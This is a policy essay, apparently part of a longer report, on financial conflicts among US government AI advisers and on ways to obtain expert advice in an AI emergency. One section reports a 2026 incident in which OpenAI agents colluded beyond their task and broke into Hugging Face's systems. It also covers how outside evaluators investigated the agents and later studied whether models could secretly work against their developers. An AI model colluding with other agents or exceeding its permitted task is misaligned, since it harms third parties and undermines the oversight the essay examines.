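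The biggest dispute was over the investments Sacks kept. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed many of the companies as software or hardware businesses, although they advertised themselves as AI businesses. Sacks rejected the article's account of his conflicts. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that OGE had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that government service had cost him money.

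Both sides had a point. By 2025 almost every software company claimed to use AI, so the number of AI companies Sacks had stakes in is a poor measure of how much he could gain from a particular policy. A hundred tiny stakes may matter less than one large one. The values of his stakes would have settled the question, but the waivers did not include enough of them for readers to judge. The White House had removed part of his conflict and permitted the rest, and it explained its reasons more fully than it disclosed his holdings.

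### From the White House to the science council

In March 2026 Sacks moved his work to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Trump had named both men co-chairs the year before, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Accounts of what Sacks gave up differ, but his title changed more than his access did. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) both reported that he had stepped down from his White House role. But in March, Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted a senior presidential adviser as saying that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar." That September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech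 is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

The council had 13 other members when Trump announced it, and can have up to 24. At least eight of the 13 run, founded or invest in companies that sell AI models, chips or computing power, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. The American Institute of Physics listed their companies beside their names, so anyone could see these conflicts.

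The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the council would bring together "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government." Earlier presidents had similar councils, and President Obama's included Eric Schmidt while he was Google's executive chairman. Senator Warren argued that Trump's choices favored big donors over independent experts, according to Particle News. Several members or their companies had given money to Trump's causes, including the White House ballroom. That does not show that anyone was chosen because of a donation, since a president who wanted leading chip and software executives would probably have invited Huang and Zuckerberg anyway. The stronger criticism is that the first list included so few people without company interests to protect.

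The council only advises. Members of earlier councils served as special government employees. If Sacks does too, Section 208 would still cover him, but the White House could give him the more lenient waiver for advisory committees. That waiver is reasonable for a committee that meets a few times a year and publishes reports, but less so for a co-chair who also advises the president on the same industry.

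### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force. Trump called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Clayton had been a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, a report by the news agency AFP in the Korea Times, said Clayton had no background in the technology industry and that Sacks and Huang still advised the president on AI.

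Trump's Super Intelligence Force reviews AI policy and has some coordinating duties, but it does not appear to have emergency powers. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Under its charter, the force is to study AI's risks and recommend ways to improve the government's response to incidents under existing authorities. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials said the force would rely mainly on the industry to manage risk.

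CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* described how the task force divided its work at its first meeting on 15 October. The table adds the participants' careers, taken mostly from Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

| Person | Main government post | Role in the force | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs it, and helps lead work on a voluntary safety accord with AI companies | Corporate law, and chairman of the investment firm Apollo |
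| Emil Michael | Defense Department technology chief | Reporting of incidents, and the response to them | Chief business officer of Uber, 2013–17 |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Critical infrastructure | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility | Private law practice and government |
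| David Sacks | Co-chair of the science council | Outside participant who leads the risk study | Co-founder of Craft Ventures |

The other outside participant, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, served for years on the board of C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses and the government.

The four officials in the table hold posts that require Senate confirmation. Section 208 covers them, and their financial reports and the ethics agreements they signed as nominees are public. This is a large improvement on Slaoui's terms. But officials wrote those agreements for the nominees' original jobs. The director of OPM sets personnel policy, which rarely changes the value of an AI company, so an ethics officer might reasonably have let Kupor keep an investment that would matter a lot once he joined the force. Section 208 applies to his new duties too, but somebody has to compare his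 holdings with those duties. It is unclear whether anyone did so for the four officials before October.

Kupor's background makes that check important. Partners in venture capital firms often keep a share of the profits from old funds after they leave, and Andreessen Horowitz has backed several frontier developers. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, sits on the science council, and another former partner, Sriram Krishnan, was the White House's senior AI adviser until June 2026. The president has therefore heard about AI from several people with one firm's view of the market, though their shared connection does not prove that they act together. OPM is also one of the offices that Public Citizen asked to rule on Slaoui's status, so Kupor, as its director, would need to take particular care over his own position.

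Clayton's own ties are to finance. The biography published by his office, ODNI, says he chaired Apollo's board and advised the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell between his posts at the Securities and Exchange Commission and in Manhattan. Apollo has invested heavily in data centers. The ethics rule on former employers has a one-year limit, which had passed by the time he took over the force. Section 208 would cover any Apollo shares he still owned.

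### Who will write the risk study

Clayton said on 16 October that Sacks would lead the force's study of AI risks. In November the White House said Trump had asked the science council for a report on the risks, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español. These seem to be the same study. If so, although the force's chairman comes from outside the technology industry, a venture capitalist and a council full of technology executives are to assess the technology's dangers.

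Sacks had already told CBS News that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. KUNR reported that he had also supported the idea of a slowdown by AI companies and told their leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." The two positions are consistent because both leave the decision to the companies. This policy suits an investor who wants to avoid regulation, but many people without investments also support it.

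Clayton, who came from outside the industry, reached much the same conclusion as Sacks. In a September interview quoted by Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he rejected a pause and said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. This makes it harder to attribute Sacks's views to his portfolio, although the comparison is imperfect because Clayton works for a president who had already ruled out tighter regulation.

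Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that Clayton had received mostly positive marks in Washington and quoted praise for him as "a problem-solver with good instincts." A chairman like that may well question the findings of Sacks's study. But he will depend on specialists for technical judgments, as did the cabinet secretaries who approved Slaoui's recommendations. An independent review of the study before publication and a list of the interests of everyone who worked on it would both help.

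As a council member, Huang probably falls under the rules for special government employees, but he can also talk to the president informally. Under the Justice Department's 1977 opinion, such talks alone do not make someone a federal employee, so Section 208 does not apply if Huang tells Trump by phone that a limit on chip exports is a mistake. Huang's role at Nvidia is well known, and the president can allow for it, but informal advice is harder to allow for when the public doesn't know about the conversation.

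### The outside checks

The force's 120 days end in February 2027, and its members may continue if Trump extends its work. Until it reports, outsiders can judge it mainly by its members and by the other offices that deal with the same companies.

One of those offices is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. According to the longer account in Independent en Español, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress the center's findings to please technology companies. Others thought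 that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Whether it publishes its results would be a good test of which side is right, because even with more money, it could not serve as a public check on Sacks's study if its results stayed unpublished.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memorandum under which Justice Department offices should, if asked, notify the department's task force when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. This could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company separately. It would also give political appointees an early chance to stop a case against a company whose chief executive advises the president, though there is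 no evidence that they have done so.

Congress may look more closely at technology companies' dealings with the administration from January 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expected the newly elected Democratic majorities to investigate them. The majorities would have the subpoena power that Clyburn's subcommittee had in 2020. But many of the members who would investigate have similar conflicts. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* found that the households of at least 106 members held AI investments worth between $82.8 million and $325 million. At least 44 of the members who owned AI shares sat on committees that handle AI safety, chips or related subjects. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, reported household AI holdings worth between $8.5 million and $38 million.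 Members must disclose such investments, but Section 208 does not apply to them, and no other law stops them from owning shares in the companies they oversee.

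## Appointing a frontier developer's expert in an AI emergency

In 2020 HHS said it could hardly find a vaccine expert without a financial interest in the industry. An official with days to decide whether to shut down a dangerous AI system would probably say the same about AI experts and frontier developers. The claim would be partly true, but the official would need both general technical skill and knowledge of the particular system, and an insider from a rival company would have only the skill.

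### Where AI expertise sits

The general skills useful in an AI emergency include designing tests, reading records of what an AI agent did, and judging what it might do next. People learn these in universities, nonprofits, security firms and government institutes as well as in companies. By contrast, usually only a developer's own staff know how it trained a model, what its logs leave out, which safeguards were on, and which customers would lose an essential service if the model stopped. A researcher from a rival company does not know these things either. Her advantage over a university researcher is experience building models at the same scale, which is valuable but does not make her the only person who could help.

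The US government is short of both. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examines unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Its scientists should therefore know something about each company's systems, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (FedScoop) reported that a House bill would double the center's $10 million budget, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought it needed closer to $100 million a year.

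In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director after realizing he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. A government that pays less than the companies and also turns away people who have worked for them will find experts scarcer than they are. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

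Some experts work outside the companies when someone pays them to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times the federal center's annual budget. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts significant free use of the companies' models.

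Some questions would be impossible for anyone to answer reliably. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that testing many agents together adds so many sources of variation that "It's a mess." In an emergency, a developer's senior scientist might sound more certain than an outsider but not know much more.

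### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test cooperated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Company staff and outsiders both investigated the breach, so it is a good case for judging how much outsiders can learn.

OpenAI led the main investigation. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Dubach noted in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face investigated its own systems with help from outside forensic specialists. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did that work and described its terms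 in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | Terms of the METR and Redwood investigation |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and 1.2 million entries from their message board |
| People | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
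| No access | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI, and dates chosen by OpenAI |
| Excluded | The safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned repairs |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The three investigators had enough general skill to reconstruct a very complicated incident, but they relied on OpenAI for nearly all the evidence. They reached an agreement with the company on 29 July. After the first visit they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete their records were. OpenAI later calculated that the transcripts they used on the second visit covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. They had a nearly complete set by mid-August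 and published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, which is longer than an official deciding whether to suspend a model could have waited.

Money was a smaller obstacle, but it would matter to a government team. The free computing that Wijk and colleagues used in six days was worth 4 percent of the federal center's annual budget. They used it mostly to run GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because no person could have read all the records in time. Copies of the model had made up about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The investigators warned that the model had made errors in its analysis and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

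Someone who owns no shares in a company can still have a reason to go easy on it. An evaluator, for example, can refuse a company's money and still need its cooperation. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said these worries "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Their candor is to their credit, and it lets readers judge the problem for themselves.

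### How AI shares differ from vaccine shares

Slaoui could have sold his GSK shares on any trading day. Employees of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, can also sell their shares on a public market, subject to company rules. SpaceX, a "rocket-and-AI company" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*) that now includes xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on 19 November. OpenAI still appears to be private.

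Employees may be unable to sell all their shares soon after their company lists. Anthropic's lock-up agreements bar most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days, and its co-founders and largest holders for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. An employee with $20 million of stock could have sold about $2 million at once, but might have to wait until May 2027 to sell the rest. If an ethics officer ordered the immediate sale of all the stock, the employee would have to break the lock-up agreement to comply.

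Many AI researchers also have unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay at the company for a set time. They cannot sell these shares and usually lose them if they resign to work for the government. Taking leave instead would maintain a tie to their employer. A young researcher's vested and unvested shares in one company may make up almost everything she owns.

Recusal is harder in AI than it was in Operation Warp Speed, which chose from more than 100 vaccine candidates, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An adviser who recuses herself from matters that affect her employer or its close competitors may have nothing left to advise on.

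The companies also own parts of each other. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, The Tech Portal reported, and six companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, together bought another $26 billion when Anthropic listed. Google competes with Anthropic but also profits when Anthropic does well, so an official could not easily tell which way a Google scientist's shares in Google might bias the scientist's advice on Anthropic.

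An adviser in an AI emergency would also face a different kind of decision. Slaoui helped choose which companies to pay, and the program could back six of them. The AI adviser might have to recommend stopping the main product of her own company or of its competitor. The government has already acted against a single developer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, according to Financial Express. The Food and Drug Administration could still have rejected a poor vaccine that the program had backed, but AI models don't need any American agency's approval before release.

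Finally, many people in the field have strong views about how dangerous AI is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Others in the industry think such fears are exaggerated. A researcher who resigns and sells all her shares will still hold her opinion. The government should not treat that opinion as a conflict of interest, since it often comes from the expertise the government wants. But the official should ask about it and hear from someone who disagrees.

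### A researcher asked to judge a rival

Suppose Alder and Birch are private frontier developers. A Birch model has begun attacking computer networks, and an official with the legal power to suspend it has two days to decide. The official wants advice from a senior safety researcher at Alder. She owns $20 million of Alder stock, of which $12 million has vested, and has $1 million in savings. The companies and figures are invented.

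Her financial stake is large, and a suspension could raise or lower its value. If Birch's customers move to Alder and Alder's value rises by 5 percent, she gains $1 million on paper. If the suspension frightens investors in every AI company and Alder loses 20 percent, she loses $4 million. The official therefore cannot correct for her interest just by assuming that she wants to hurt Birch.

The expert should be appointed as a special government employee for her two weeks of work, which would make her subject to Section 208. A contract like Slaoui's would avoid the statute without removing the conflict. Section 208 would treat Alder's interests as hers while she was still employed there, even on unpaid leave, so selling her shares would not be enough. The exemption for small holdings would not cover those shares, because it applies only to publicly traded securities.

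She could argue that any benefit to Alder from suspending Birch's model is too speculative for Section 208 to apply. That argument is weaker than it would be in a crowded industry, because a suspended developer's customers have few other developers to turn to. Birch could also cite her stake if it sued over the suspension, so the conflict might make even a correct decision harder to defend.

**Authority.** The official could limit her to technical questions, such as whether the attacks are likely to continue and whether a narrower restriction would stop them, and alone decide on the suspension. As with Slaoui's board, this limit would do little to protect the decision if the official could not judge her answers, so at least one other expert should answer the same questions separately. She should also see as little as possible of Birch's confidential technology because, unlike Slaoui, who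 had retired from GSK, she would return to a competitor within weeks and still know what she had read.

**Disclosure.** The confidential Form 450 would show that she owned Alder stock but not how much. The official should also know how many shares she has, when the unvested shares vest, the latest share price and its date, any promise from Alder to rehire her, and her investments in other AI companies.

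She probably could not sell her shares in two days, because private companies often have to approve a sale and she would need a buyer. By then she might also know about a government decision that would change the price. If Alder bought the shares or released the unvested ones early, it would be paying a large sum to someone about to advise on its rival. It is hard to see how an official could honestly sign an ordinary waiver, which would have to state that a stake worth about 95 percent of her wealth was "not so substantial" as to matter.

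She should give her advice in writing before she learns what the official prefers. An evaluator with no stake in either company should check that advice against Birch's records. The department's inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress should receive the advice and her disclosures within a week.

On these facts, the official should not appoint her. The loss would be smaller than it first appears, because she has never seen Birch's logs and would have to ask Birch's staff the same questions any other outsider would. She could still tell the official what she knows about AI systems in general without joining the discussion of what to do.

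### Why a donation clause would fail

HHS might have handled her shares as it did Slaoui's, by having her promise to donate any gain above an industry index. That calculation requires a share price at the start and end of her service, and a suitable index.

A private company's shares are priced only occasionally, for example when it raises money. Suppose Alder raised money in March, the researcher served for two weeks in July, and investors paid 50 percent more for the shares in December. Nobody could tell how much of the increase occurred during those two weeks. If the contract used the most recent price at the start and end of her service, the return would be zero and she would owe nothing, whatever effect her advice had on Alder's value.

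Expert estimates would not solve this problem. Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83 on the evening before its listing, and the first public trade the next morning was at $111.50, about 34 percent higher. A stake worth $20 million at the first price was worth almost $27 million at the second. An error of that size would easily exceed the effect of two weeks of advice.

The index would be an even bigger problem, because the government's decision would move the whole industry. The following figures assume that someone could measure Alder's return accurately:

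| What happens | Alder's return | Index return | Her gain on $20 million | Donation she owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official suspends Birch's model, and Alder wins its customers while other AI shares fall | +5% | −10% | $1 million | $3 million |
| The official leaves the model running, and all AI shares rise in relief | +10% | +10% | $2 million | Nothing |

In the first case she would owe three times her gain, and so have a reason to oppose a suspension. In the second she would keep everything she made from a decision she had recommended. Using a broad stock market index would reduce this problem, but she would then also owe money for ordinary changes in the AI industry. Since she could not easily sell private shares to pay the donation, she might have to give the shares to the government, which would then own part of a company it was supposed to oversee.

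### Six alternative arrangements

The table compares six ways to get expert help without repeating the terms of Slaoui's appointment. The drawbacks are judgments based on the cases above, and "analysis" marks an idea not taken from a particular published proposal.

| Arrangement | Origin | Cost in speed | Cost in talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts cleared in advance | Analysis, building on Kratsios's idea of short government postings | Months of preparation, then very little | Some would refuse limits on their investments for a crisis that might never come |
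| Forced sale with tax relief | Analysis, extending an existing tax rule | Days for freely traded shares, weeks or months for private ones | Loses people with large unvested holdings |
| Company staff as witnesses | Analysis | Very little | Keeps most of their knowledge, but not their judgment on what to do |
| Paired advisers from rival firms | Analysis | Two ethics reviews, and time to settle disagreements | Needs two willing experts at once |
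| Independent evaluators with standing access | Published proposals and pilots | Very little if access is already in place, weeks if it is not | Relies on a small group of people |
| Disclosure within days | Adapted from the CORE Act | One to three days | May put off people who value privacy |

The most useful preparation would be to have **experts cleared in advance**. Kratsios told Congress that the federal center should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop. The government could extend that idea by keeping a list of academics, evaluators and former company staff who had already sold their AI shares, passed a security check and practiced with the agencies they would join. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to train a reserve of executives for national defense emergencies. Members would need a yearly payment. They would also need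 a new financial check each year, since they might join a developer after being cleared. The list should include people with different views on AI risk.

**A forced sale** would remove the financial conflict most completely, but current tax law discourages it for short appointments. If the Alder researcher sold her $12 million of vested shares and had paid almost nothing for them, she could owe nearly $2.9 million in federal tax at the 23.8 percent rate. As a special government employee, she could not defer that tax. Congress could extend tax deferral to emergency advisers, perhaps only for assets that an ethics officer had ordered them to sell. This would not help with unvested shares or with private shares that have no buyer. It would work best for employees of Alphabet and Meta, and for those at Anthropic once their lock-ups end.

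**Calling company staff as witnesses** would let the government use their knowledge. Birch's engineers know the most about Birch's model but have the most to lose from a suspension, so they should inform the decision without taking part in it. They would explain the logs, answer questions, and leave before officials discussed what to do. They would not need to sell any holdings, and federal law already makes it a crime to lie to officials about a material fact.

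Witnesses may still be afraid of their employers. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The government would have to protect witnesses from dismissal and interview them without company lawyers controlling their answers.

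**Pairing advisers from rival firms** would let each expose the other's weak arguments. An Alder researcher might point out a danger that a Birch researcher had played down, and the Birch researcher might show that Alder's models behaved in the same way. This works only if the official deciding between them can follow the argument. It would fail where the two shared an interest, such as avoiding a rule that applied to every developer. Cross-ownership could also weaken the rivalry. Each adviser would learn the other company's trade secrets unless officials first separated them from the technical evidence, which could take longer than the emergency allowed.

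Independent evaluators with standing access could prevent the kind of delay that slowed the Hugging Face investigation. That July, METR proposed that such teams be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood had the transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model.

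Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports, though it can ask them to remove a few kinds of confidential information. It compared the arrangement to the inspectors that bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is helpful but flatters Anthropic, because bank inspectors work for a government agency with legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

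OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. Under one of them, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo may publish unfavorable findings, but it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they fell short of OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. It is unclear whether evaluators at either company could brief a government official in an emergency without the company's permission, a right that any agreement meant for emergencies should give them.

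Payment is still a problem. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, while METR refuses companies' money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. They were right to object, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if it angered Anthropic. A public fund that collected money from all the developers and chose the evaluators would remove the need for both donations and direct payment.

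The other limit is the number of evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. His objection is less serious in an emergency, because they could advise on one dangerous model without auditing the whole company. But METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the same few people might have to respond to incidents at both at once. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted outside investigators to have access like that of the federal board that investigates plane crashes, with a law to require it if companies refused. That would make access depend less on companies' goodwill, but it would not by itself supply more investigators.

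**Disclosure within days** would be the least burdensome of the six measures. An AI version of the CORE Act could start by requiring a short summary, published within three days of an appointment, of the adviser's job ties and AI holdings, with vesting dates and broad value bands. Given the results of the disclosure experiments, the summary should supplement rather than replace the other measures, and experts should know about it before they accept the job.
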